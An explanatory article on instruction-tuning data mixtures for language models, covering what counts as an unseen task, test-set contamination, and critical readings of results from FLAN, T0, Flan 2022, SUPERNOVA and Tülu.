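# Instruction-tuning data mixtures, generalisation to unseen tasks, and test-set contamination

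## What is an instruction-tuning mixture, and when is a task unseen?

To build a large language model, developers first split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to assign high probability to each token given the ones before it. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about language and the world, but it tends to continue a request as if it were any other piece of text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They asked a base model with 137 billion parameters to translate "The dog runs" into French, and it produced "The dog runs after the cat".

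Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the usual remedy. Developers train the base model further on requests paired with good responses. These pairs nearly always come from several datasets, and the mixture consists of those datasets and the share each one gets. Developers hope that a model trained on many kinds of request will also handle kinds that were absent from the mixture. This is hard to establish, partly because researchers mean several different things by "absent", and partly because a test score can rise for reasons that have little to do with generalisation.

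### The training loss

Mechanically, instruction tuning is close to the original text prediction. The developer joins a request and its response into one sequence, with markers to show where each begins, and the model again predicts every token from the preceding ones. What changes is which predictions count. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in a form equivalent to this:

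L = − Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the j-th token of the sequence and p is the probability that the model gives it. The mask mⱼ equals 1 if the token belongs to the response and 0 if it belongs to the request. The model still uses the request to predict the response, but errors in predicting the request's own tokens add nothing to the loss. If the response is the single token "No" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

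The standard reason for masking the request, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, is that the model should learn to answer, and a loss on the request wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) instead proposes including the request's tokens in the loss and leaving out only the fixed markers. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave requests and responses separate loss weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models across five base models and three datasets. The conventional weights (0 for the request, 1 for the response) never had the best average over five benchmarks, and the best weights beat them by a relative 6.55% on average.

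That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the conventional setting was one of 35 that they tried for each pairing of model and dataset. It would seldom have come first even if the weights made no difference. They also picked the winning weights on the same five benchmarks they used to report the gains, which range from under 1% to about 20%. A better loss than the response-only loss may well exist, but the response-only loss remains the convention.

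### Where the data come from

One way to get requests is to convert existing datasets, such as those for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. In one item from an inference dataset that Wei and colleagues used, a speaker describes riding a bike in front of the television and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it". The dataset pairs this passage with a hypothesis, "she really enjoys it", and a label.

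A template turns the item into an instruction. The passage comes first, followed by the question "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?" and the options yes, no and impossible to say. The correct response is "No". The same template works for every other item in the dataset, with a new passage and hypothesis filled in. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset for judging whether a film review is positive could also supply requests to write a review.

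Dolly, a dataset from the software company Databricks, includes the request "Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope", with the response "Tope". Someone wrote both the question and the answer for instruction tuning, rather than adapting them from an older dataset. The next item in Dolly is a quite different question, about why camels can survive for long without water.

The two examples stand for two of the three main sources of data:

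- Task collections are existing language-processing datasets that researchers have rewritten as instructions with templates. Wei and colleagues converted 62 datasets for the first version of Flan. Super-NaturalInstructions has more than 1,600 tasks.
- Human-written instructions are requests and answers that people composed from scratch. Dolly holds about 15,000, the work of thousands of Databricks employees according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Hugging Face's *No Robots* has 10,000 by skilled annotators. Open Assistant belongs here as well.
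- Synthetic data are requests or answers that another language model generated. Alpaca, for instance, consists of 52,000 pairs from an OpenAI model.

These categories overlap. ShareGPT combines prompts from real users with responses from various models. The "human data mixture" of Wang and colleagues includes Dolly and Open Assistant, but also the Flan task collection, which they count as human because people wrote its instructions. A result for that mixture is therefore not a result for human-written instructions alone.

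The share of each dataset in a mixture matters as much as which datasets are included. If developers pool all the examples, the largest datasets dominate. Wei and colleagues limited each dataset to 30,000 examples and gave no extra sampling weight for examples beyond the first 3,000. Under these rules, a dataset with 30,000 examples is sampled 15 times as often as one with 200, compared with 150 times as often under plain pooling. Wang and colleagues instead pooled their datasets after cutting the largest task collections to 100,000 examples each.

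Example counts can be misleading, though, because response lengths differ between datasets. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average Open Assistant response is almost seven times as long as the average Flan v2 response. Only response tokens count towards the loss, so if the developer averages the loss over all of them, one Open Assistant response carries, on average, about as much weight as seven from Flan v2.

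Preference training usually follows instruction tuning, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as fine-tuning on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Reinforcement learning then commonly rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used all three stages in this order for the family of fully open models in *Olmo 3*.

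### Four meanings of "unseen"

Suppose researchers want to test a model on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a small inference dataset. They could truthfully call the test "unseen" in any of four situations.

| Sense of "unseen" | What it means for a test on RTE |
|---|---|
| New items from a trained dataset | The mixture contains RTE's training items, and the test uses other RTE items |
| New dataset of a trained task type | The mixture contains other inference datasets but nothing from RTE |
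| New task type | The mixture contains no inference dataset at all |
| Benchmark the developers did not consult | The developers looked at no RTE score until they had settled the mixture |

Papers often call a task held-in if the mixture contains examples of it and held-out if it does not. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by task type, and counted a dataset as held-out only if the mixture contained nothing from its cluster. When testing natural language inference, they also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to deciding whether one follows from the other. This rule requires training a separate model for each cluster tested.

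*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measures performance on new items, new datasets and new task types separately, within a collection of about 2,000 tasks. Separate scores are useful because an average can hide where a model has improved. Suppose a mixture includes a yes-or-no inference dataset in which, for 90% of the items, the answer is "no" exactly when the hypothesis contains a negative word. A model that has learned only this pattern will answer 90 of 100 new items from the dataset correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. On 100 four-option questions of a type that the mixture lacks, the pattern doesn't help, and the model gets about 25 right, the same as by guessing. Its average over the two tests is still 57.5%, up from 37.5% for guessing, and a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the model had become better in general.

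Whether a test counts as a new task type or only a new dataset depends on how finely one sorts tasks, and there is no agreed way to sort them. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Flan Collection* that each paper defines datasets, tasks and task categories in its own way. They treat MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as held-out because their mixture does not include it, although the mixture does include the original Flan datasets, one of which consists of four-option school science questions. Under the stricter rule of Wei and colleagues, MMLU would arguably count as a new dataset of a trained task type.

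Whether a benchmark is unseen in the last sense depends on whether the developers used it to choose the mixture. Developers try many mixtures and keep the one that scores best on their development benchmarks. Some of that mixture's advantage will come from luck or a close fit to those particular tests, even if it contains nothing that resembles them. So a benchmark can involve an entirely new task type and still have guided the choice of data. Iyer and colleagues reserved 35 of their evaluation tasks for comparing training strategies, which left the others for measuring the final models.

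Recent models complicate the distinctions above, which assume that the base model had no practice at following instructions before it was trained on the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in a late, 100-billion-token stage of Olmo 3's base training, to prepare the model for the training that followed. A task type can therefore be missing from the mixture and still be familiar to the model. Outsiders can check for this in Olmo 3, whose data are public, but not in most leading models.

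### Contamination and the legitimate training split

A model may have seen a test item at any stage of training. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as "any leakage of information that provides a signal for the correct label" of at least one test item. Besides exact copies, this covers reworded questions with their answers, open questions that appear in the training data as multiple-choice ones and, for tasks such as summarisation, answers without their questions. Palavalli and colleagues generally exclude cases where the model saw only the questions, though some other researchers count these for classification tasks.

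Many benchmarks come with a training split, a portion that their makers published for people to train on, so using it is legitimate. Wei and colleagues took 2,290 examples from RTE for training and 200 for development, and they tested on a different 277. Training on the 2,290 does not contaminate a model, but training on any of the 277 with its answer does, at least for that item. Once a model has trained on the 2,290, its RTE score measures performance on new items from a trained dataset. The developers can no longer describe that score as "zero-shot", which means that the model had no training examples of the task.

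Training on the test task lies between the two. The data resemble a benchmark's task but don't include its test items, as when a developer generates thousands of school arithmetic problems before testing on a set of school arithmetic problems. This is not contamination, and it is sensible if the goal is a model that can do arithmetic, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model would do on new kinds of task. We can't always distinguish the cases by the size of the gain. Palavalli and colleagues found that for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, extra data from the same domain often helped as much as the test data did.

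### The benchmarks that recur

Eight benchmarks come up again and again in research on mixtures.

| Benchmark | What it asks of a model |
|---|---|
| MMLU | About 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level |
| GSM8K | School-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps |
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks of logical deduction and multi-step reasoning on which earlier models did worse than people |
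| IFEval | Requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words |
| AlpacaEval | 805 open-ended requests, where a judge model compares each response with a reference model's |
| HumanEval | Writing a Python function from a description, which test cases then check |
| MBPP | Short beginner-level Python problems, also with test cases |

Several of these now leave little room for improvement. Ettinger and colleagues report 96.2% on MATH and 93.8% on IFEval for their strongest openly released model, which has 32 billion parameters. Their previous-generation model of the same size scored 49.2% and 85.8%.

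## Do large task collections help with tasks a model has not seen?

Large base models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could do many language tasks without being trained for them if the prompt included a few worked examples. They often did much worse when given only the request (zero-shot). In autumn 2021, two groups reported that training on a large task collection made models much better at responding to zero-shot prompts, even for types of task the collection left out.

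### FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues called their tuned model FLAN. The table compares its zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, on six held-out datasets with that of the same 137-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning.

| Test | Random guessing | Base model | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25.0 | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 25.0 | 42.0 | 61.7 |
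| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 50.0 | 79.5 | 92.2 |
| ANLI R1 (inference) | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 50.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0 | 68.3 | 67.3 |

FLAN also beat GPT-3, a somewhat larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested zero-shot and FLAN used the template that did best on development data. But FLAN's improvement over its base model was very uneven. It beat the base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Wei and colleagues argue that an instruction adds little on these tests because they require continuing a sentence, which a base model does anyway.

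The two largest gains in the table deserve some suspicion. OpenBookQA and ARC both consist of four-option science questions, but Wei and colleagues classified the first as reading comprehension and the second as closed-book question answering, so each was in the training mixture when they tested the other. The prompts also differed. FLAN's prompts listed the possible answers, while the base model got prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3.

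The translation results suggest another explanation for the gains. From French to English, the base model scored 7.2 zero-shot on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and 34.7 when the prompt included five examples. FLAN scored 35.5 zero-shot. The base model could evidently already translate, and instruction tuning mainly got it to do so on request, which is very useful but different from teaching it a new skill.

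Wei and colleagues also varied the training mixture. Scores on three held-out clusters rose with every cluster they added except sentiment analysis. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the held-out average by almost 10%, but writing more templates per dataset made hardly any difference. Instruction tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters and harmed those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity.

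In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tested whether a smaller model could also generalise to unseen tasks. One popular hypothesis was that base models handle new tasks because web text implicitly contains many tasks, such as pages of trivia questions with their answers. If so, training explicitly on many tasks might achieve the same with fewer parameters. Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters. They held out four task types from training at once: natural language inference, pronoun reference, word senses and sentence completion. They held out sentence completion because it might be too similar to inference.

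T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times as large, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, and it beat its base model on all 11. Sanh and colleagues took more care than was usual to keep the test data out of their decisions. They chose the final version of the model by its scores on the training datasets, and for each test they reported the median score over all prompts instead of the score from the best prompt. They declined to say why the method works because earlier research had cast doubt on whether models use the meaning of a prompt at all.

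### More tasks

Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) greatly increased the number of tasks and gave each one a written definition with examples of good and bad answers. Its standard English split has 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on this split, scored 62.0 on the test tasks, compared with 32.3 for T0, using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer (cited in Kung and Peng, 2023, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*).

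That lead is less impressive than it looks, because Tk-Instruct was trained on hundreds of tasks in the same format as the test tasks and T0 was not. Longpre and colleagues later trained the same base model, the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL, separately on several collections. It scored 35.6% on MMLU zero-shot after training on Super-NaturalInstructions and 46.1% after training on the prompt collection used to train T0.

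OPT-IML, the collection with three separately scored levels of generalisation, was larger still. Iyer and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model on it that scored 49.1% on MMLU. Longpre and colleagues got 50.3% from T5-XL with a collection called Flan 2022, which by their estimate includes about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks. The number of tasks can't explain the higher score. The mixture may not fully explain it either, because the base models differ, but it was reasonable to look at how Longpre and colleagues had prepared and combined the tasks.

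### What the Flan 2022 ablations found

They examined four techniques by removing each in turn and retraining T5-XL.

- Chain-of-thought data are examples whose responses write out the reasoning before the answer.
- Few-shot templates put two, three or five worked examples in front of the request. The rest of the mixture has the request alone.
- Mixture balancing means choosing a weight for each source of tasks. Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time to see which mattered, then set the weights partly by intuition.
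- Input inversion swaps what the model reads and what it must write. Given a piece of code, for example, it has to produce the programming question that the code solves. The older collections already contained some inverted tasks, so they added inversions for dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data, at a rate of three for every ten ordinary examples.

The scores below are zero-shot percentages. "Held-in" is the average over eight tasks that were in the mixture.

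| Training mixture for T5-XL | Held-in | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022, everything | 73.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 47.5 | 18.2 |
| Without few-shot templates | 72.5 | 47.3 | 27.6 |
| Without mixture balancing | 71.2 | 45.4 | 15.1 |
| Without added input inversion | 73.8 | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Flan 2021 only | 68.4 | 41.4 | 28.1 |

The first two columns of scores show that removing a technique lowers held-in scores by at most 2.6 points but MMLU scores by up to 8.6. Developers who looked only at held-in scores would have discarded input inversion as useless, even though it helped MMLU scores the most of the four techniques. A plausible reason is that inversion makes the collection more varied without adding new data, and variety matters more for tasks outside the collection than for tasks inside it.

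The exact sizes of these effects may not be reliable. Longpre and colleagues give one score per mixture without a margin of error, and results on BIG-Bench Hard do not always agree with those on MMLU. On BIG-Bench Hard, the older Flan 2021 collection beats the full mixture zero-shot but loses 28.3 to 39.3 when the prompt includes examples. The value of balancing also seems to depend on what it replaces, since in a separate experiment their chosen weights beat equal weights by only 0.8 points on MMLU. The table also has no row for the untuned T5-XL, so readers can use it to compare mixtures but not to measure how much instruction tuning itself helped.

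Longpre and colleagues then varied the number of tasks, training models of five sizes on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks and on the full set of just over 1,800. MMLU scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tasks:

score ≈ a + b · log₂(number of tasks)

So each doubling added about the same number of points, b, and going from 800 tasks to 1,600 helped about as much as going from 100 to 200. Only the smallest model scored best with fewer than the full set of tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that 40 tasks might use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, because all but the largest of these models were smaller than that. Held-in scores, by contrast, peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly as other tasks took up more of the training. Longpre and colleagues warn against simply extrapolating the curve,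 because adding many tasks from a single source can help little.

### Was MMLU really new?

The evidence for generalisation in Flan 2022 comes largely from MMLU. Longpre and colleagues kept MMLU held out by deleting the MMLU questions that Super-NaturalInstructions contained. But the training mixture still had many multiple-choice questions, in templates that varied how the options appeared, and three of the eight held-in tasks were sets of school science questions. The MMLU questions were therefore new, and many covered new subjects, but their format was familiar.

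Longpre and colleagues included the eight held-in tasks in every run, so even the model trained on eight tasks had practised on multiple-choice science questions. The scaling curve's rise from 8 tasks to 1,800 therefore can't come from meeting the format for the first time. But larger random subsets would usually contain more knowledge questions, so the rise could still come from extra practice at answering them, which would be a case of training on the test task.

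### The output-format objection

Kung and Peng went further, arguing that much of the gain from instruction tuning might come from models learning what an answer should look like, while making little use of the instructions.

Researchers trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on several altered versions of Super-NaturalInstructions. In one, they replaced each classification task's definition with a bare list of its labels, so the definition of a task that asked which of two sentences makes a story implausible became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks, they deleted the definition entirely. On unseen tasks, models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions. In another version, they kept the definitions but paired the worked examples with wrong answers. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and only a slight difference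 with 200.

Their best-known result uses a baseline that picks at random from each task's valid labels. The untuned model gave a valid label only 27% of the time and got 12.8% of classification answers exactly right. After training on one example per task, it gave a valid label 97% of the time and got 43% of answers exactly right. The random baseline gets 42.6%. The 30-point gain is therefore about what one would expect if the model had learned only to reply with a valid label, so it need not mean that the model learned to follow instructions.

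The same experiments also show the limits of the objection. With 200 training items per task, the score rose to 52%, well above guessing. T0 scored 34% on the same tests, below the random baseline, because over a third of its answers were not valid labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose among the valid labels, it scored 51.3%, so its formatting errors had hidden some ability beyond guessing. They don't report the untuned model's score under the same constraint, so we can't tell how much of that ability came from instruction tuning.

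Other evidence comes from how Sanh and colleagues scored T0. On multiple-choice tests, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model scored this way can't lose marks for an invalid label, and T0 still beat its base model. Wei and colleagues also tried training without instructions, on bare inputs and outputs, and the average over four held-out clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Labelling each input with its task and dataset, in both training and testing, gave 47.0. Kung and Peng accept that definitions help, but argue that they do so only by conveying the possible outputs.

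Model size may account for part of the disagreement. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and at that size the full definitions added about 3 points. Later work extends their argument beyond classification. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models learn to follow instructions even when trained on responses alone. The proposed reason is that a base model already assigns a higher probability to a good response to the given instruction than to a good response to a random one. That fits the translation scores above. On this view, instruction tuning mostly brings out what the base model can already do, and the format objection explains the first large jump in scores better than the slower gains from more data and more tasks.

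### SUPERNOVA: old tasks, new training

Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *SUPERNOVA*, returned to Super-NaturalInstructions with a different training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. For each question the model makes eight attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average:

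Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₈) / 8

If three of the eight attempts are correct, Aᵢ is 0.625 for each correct attempt and −0.375 for each wrong one, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Suvarna and colleagues used a language model to select tasks suitable for training reasoning, then drew 83 of these at random. A second model rewrote the items as questions with a single checkable answer. They then discarded every question that their small test model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered correctly on all eight attempts or on none.

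To find out which tasks were worth keeping, they trained a separate copy of the model on each one and tested it on BBEH-mini, a small part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a benchmark of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The score was pass@8, the share of questions on which at least one of eight attempts is correct. Scores ranged from 13.9% after training on a task about choosing a story's ending to 21.5% after training on one about whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. Task difficulty and similarity to the benchmark, which take less compute to measure, predicted these scores poorly.

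They compared two ways of combining tasks. "Macro" mixing takes the tasks with the best average over BBEH-mini. "Micro" mixing takes the best few tasks for each of the 23 BBEH tasks and pools them. Micro mixing with the top two for each BBEH task gave a pool of 31 tasks and the highest score, 22.8%, against 21.7% for the best macro mixture. Adding more tasks did not help, in contrast to the Flan curve, but the training budget was fixed at 500 questions, so every extra task left fewer questions for the others.

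The selection looks rather noisy. The story-ending task was the worst on average, but it is in the final mixture because it ranked second for one BBEH task. The rankings for two different BBEH tasks, on arithmetic and on temporal sequences, start with the same five training tasks in the same order, probably because many of the copies tied.

The final dataset has 25,000 questions. Suvarna and colleagues report relative gains on the rest of BBEH of 64% for Qwen3-0.6B and 44% for a 4-billion-parameter version. The remaining BBEH questions come from the same 23 tasks that guided the selection, so the benchmark was not unseen in the fourth sense. They therefore also tested on MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard, ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MATH500 (a subset of MATH). For comparison, they trained the smaller model on two other collections of reasoning questions, General-Reasoner and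 Nemotron-CrossThink, with the same amount of computation. The scores are pass@8 percentages.

| Training data for Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | ZebraLogic | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.3 | 52.4 | 34.4 | 71.9 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.4 | 64.3 | 45.4 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-CrossThink | 55.7 | 69.9 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| SUPERNOVA | 56.2 | 81.5 | 49.4 | 71.4 |

The large gains are on the two benchmarks closest to BBEH, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard that also includes logic-grid puzzles. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on all four benchmarks, by 21 points on ZebraLogic and by 4 to 5 points on the others. Suvarna and colleagues describe its gain on MATH500 as transfer from non-mathematical training, but their 31 tasks include two sets of mathematical word problems.

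Guessing can also inflate pass@8 scores. One BBEH task asks whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown. Random guessing would give at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 1 − (2/3)⁸ of the questions, or about 96%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.3% before SUPERNOVA training and 71.4% after it, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 6.1%. A model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer can score below random guessing, but is unlikely to score as low as 6% for that reason alone. The Olmo model probably often gave no usable answer, perhaps because Suvarna and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Some of the gain over the untrained models may therefore come from learning to finish with an answer in the expected form.

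This doubt applies less to the comparison with the rival collections, because all the trained models had the same opportunity to learn to finish. The comparison is still not quite even, because Suvarna and colleagues chose their own tasks using more than 100 training runs but sampled the rival collections at random. SUPERNOVA leads Nemotron-CrossThink by 11.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard and by 0.3 to 1.4 points on the other three benchmarks.

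## What changes when human-written instructions are added to task collections?

Task collections consist largely of questions with short answers, but people who use a chatbot also ask for letters, explanations and plans. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers tested how much this difference matters by comparing InstructGPT with two versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one trained on the FLAN data and the other on the T0 data. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained on answers written by people and on people's judgements of its outputs.

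Human raters preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN-trained model's 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model's 79% of the time (both ±4 points) on requests like those customers sent to OpenAI's models. The FLAN- and T0-trained models beat plain GPT-3, but only about matched GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt.

This comparison did not isolate the effect of the data, because InstructGPT had been trained on requests from the same source as the test and had also had preference training. Still, the result suggests that task collections were a poor match for what customers wanted. Training for open-ended requests also had a drawback, as Longpre and colleagues note that models tuned on human feedback got worse at many traditional language tasks. It was therefore natural to try combining task collections and open-ended requests in one mixture.

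### The first Tülu study

Wang and colleagues did this in 2023. They took LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy on each of twelve datasets. They then trained two more copies on mixtures:

- The human mixture combines Flan V2 (100,000 examples sampled from Flan 2022), CoT (100,000 examples from the chain-of-thought part of the same collection), Dolly and Open Assistant.
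- The human-plus-GPT mixture adds three datasets with responses from OpenAI's models: GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues called the models trained on this mixture Tülu.

The scores in the table are percentages. For GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, the prompt included worked examples and the model wrote out its reasoning. The HumanEval score is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of ten attempts. The AlpacaEval score is the win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as judge.

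| Training data for LLaMA 13B | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
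| Human-plus-GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The four datasets in the human mixture have different strengths, and combining them preserves much of each one's benefit. The mixture retains about 95% of Flan V2's gain on MMLU and 94% of CoT's gain on GSM8K. On AlpacaEval it scores 35.0, far above either set of task data but well below Open Assistant alone. Each of the four components matches or beats the mixture on at least one test. On HumanEval the mixture does worse than the base model, probably because it is mostly task data, which greatly lowers scores on that test.

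The human-written data therefore seem to have had a large effect only on the quality of open-ended responses, as judged by GPT-4. We can't measure their contribution exactly, because Wang and colleagues did not report a mixture of Flan V2 and CoT without Dolly and Open Assistant. The human mixture adds both CoT and the human-written data to Flan V2, so the single-dataset results are the best guide to the effect of each addition.

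Open Assistant supplies only 14% of the examples in the human mixture but over 40% of the response tokens, because its responses are long. Given that share of the tokens, it is a little surprising that its influence was not stronger. The AlpacaEval score fell by 23 points when the other three datasets were added to Open Assistant.

A safety test showed even more dilution. Wang and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to elicit hateful text about various groups. The base model produced toxic text 83% of the time, the Open Assistant model 5% and the human-mixture model 77%. So a mixture can lose nearly all of the effect that one of its datasets has alone.

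### Where the GSM8K gain came from

The two datasets that people wrote from scratch had little to do with the human mixture's rise on GSM8K from 14.5 to 38.5, which looks like the best evidence in the table that the mixture improved reasoning. Training on Open Assistant alone gave 15.0 and training on Dolly alone gave 18.0. Wang and colleagues tested on a random 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, so the Open Assistant score differs from the base model's by one problem and the Dolly score by seven.

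CoT alone gave 40.0, fairly clearly because its training data included items from GSM8K. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists GSM8K among the nine datasets from which Flan 2022 and several other projects took their written-out reasoning. The items presumably come from GSM8K's training split, since Longpre and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K. They reported it in a separate group of chain-of-thought tests and did not count it among their held-out tasks.

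The human mixture's GSM8K score therefore measures performance on new items from a dataset used in training. This is a legitimate test because Wang and colleagues used the separate test split, but it is not evidence about kinds of reasoning that the mixture lacks. Flan V2's smaller gain, to 20.0, may have the same source, because the sample also contains a few of the chain-of-thought examples.

The improvement also depended on the models writing out their reasoning. When Wang and colleagues had them give only the final answer, the human-mixture model answered 6.0% of the GSM8K problems correctly and the base model 7.0%.

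### Did reasoning improve on unseen tasks?

BIG-Bench Hard is a better test of this because its tasks were held out of Flan 2022. The human mixture scored 39.6 on it, compared with 39.3 for the base model. The pattern is more complicated when the scores for answering directly and the results for larger LLaMA models are included.

| BIG-Bench Hard | Base model, direct | Human mixture, direct | Base model, with reasoning | Human mixture, with reasoning |
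|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 37.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| 30B | 41.4 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.6 |
| 65B | 46.2 | 53.1 | 58.1 | 54.8 |

The mixture improved direct answers by 5 to 7 points at every size. It did little for answers with written reasoning in the two smaller models and made them worse in the largest. When each model used whichever format gave it the higher score, the mixture raised scores by 4.6 points at 13B and 1.1 at 30B but lowered them by 3.3 at 65B. Most examples in the mixture have short answers, so it made models better at replying briefly. The larger base models gained less from this because they already did well when they wrote out their reasoning.

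The MMLU results are similar. The human mixture raised the 13B model's zero-shot score by 7.9 points, but only by 4.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, which show an untuned model what kind of answer to give. For the 65B model, the zero-shot score rose by 1.7 points and the five-example score fell by 1.9. Wang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning does not help strengthen abilities the base model already has, and warned that it can make a model forget some of them. These results fit Kung and Peng's objection that much of the gain from instruction tuning comes from learning the form of the answer.

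Kim and colleagues tested whether more varied reasoning data would generalise better to unseen tasks. They gave OpenAI's Codex questions and correct answers from 1,060 tasks in the Flan collection and had it write 1.84 million explanations. They then trained Flan-T5, which had already been tuned on the original collection, to produce these explanations before its answers.

With written reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 34.1 to 38.4 after the extra training, and the 11-billion-parameter model's rose from 38.6 to 42.2. These tasks were outside the training data. But before the extra training, both models scored higher when they answered directly, at 37.1 and 41.0. The gains here also shrink, to 1.3 and 1.6 points, when each model's better score before the training is compared with its better score after. There may have been some transfer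 to unseen reasoning tasks, but much of the improvement with written reasoning came from making it work as well as direct answers already did.

### Why judges and benchmarks rank models differently

Of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, Flan V2 gave the highest score on MMLU and the lowest on AlpacaEval, so a developer's choice of dataset could depend on which test they used.

Part of the explanation is that the tests require different kinds of response. A model can do well on a multiple-choice question by giving only the correct letter, but someone who asks for advice on a job application will be unhappy with a six-word reply, even if it is accurate. The average response in Flan V2 is 31 tokens long, so a model trained on it has had very little practice writing longer answers.

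But the judge's own taste matters as well. Wang and colleagues plotted each model's AlpacaEval score against the average number of distinct tokens in its responses and found a correlation of 0.96. The training data show the same trend, with some exceptions:

| Dataset | Average response length (tokens) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 31 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 21.9 |
| Dolly | 91 | 13.7 |
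| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 70.5 |

Comparing Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca isolates the effect of the responses, because the requests are the same. Replacing the older model's responses with GPT-4's raised the AlpacaEval score by 41 points, MMLU by 2 and GSM8K by 7. It is hard to tell how much of the 41 points comes from length, better content or GPT-4's bias towards responses that resemble its own.

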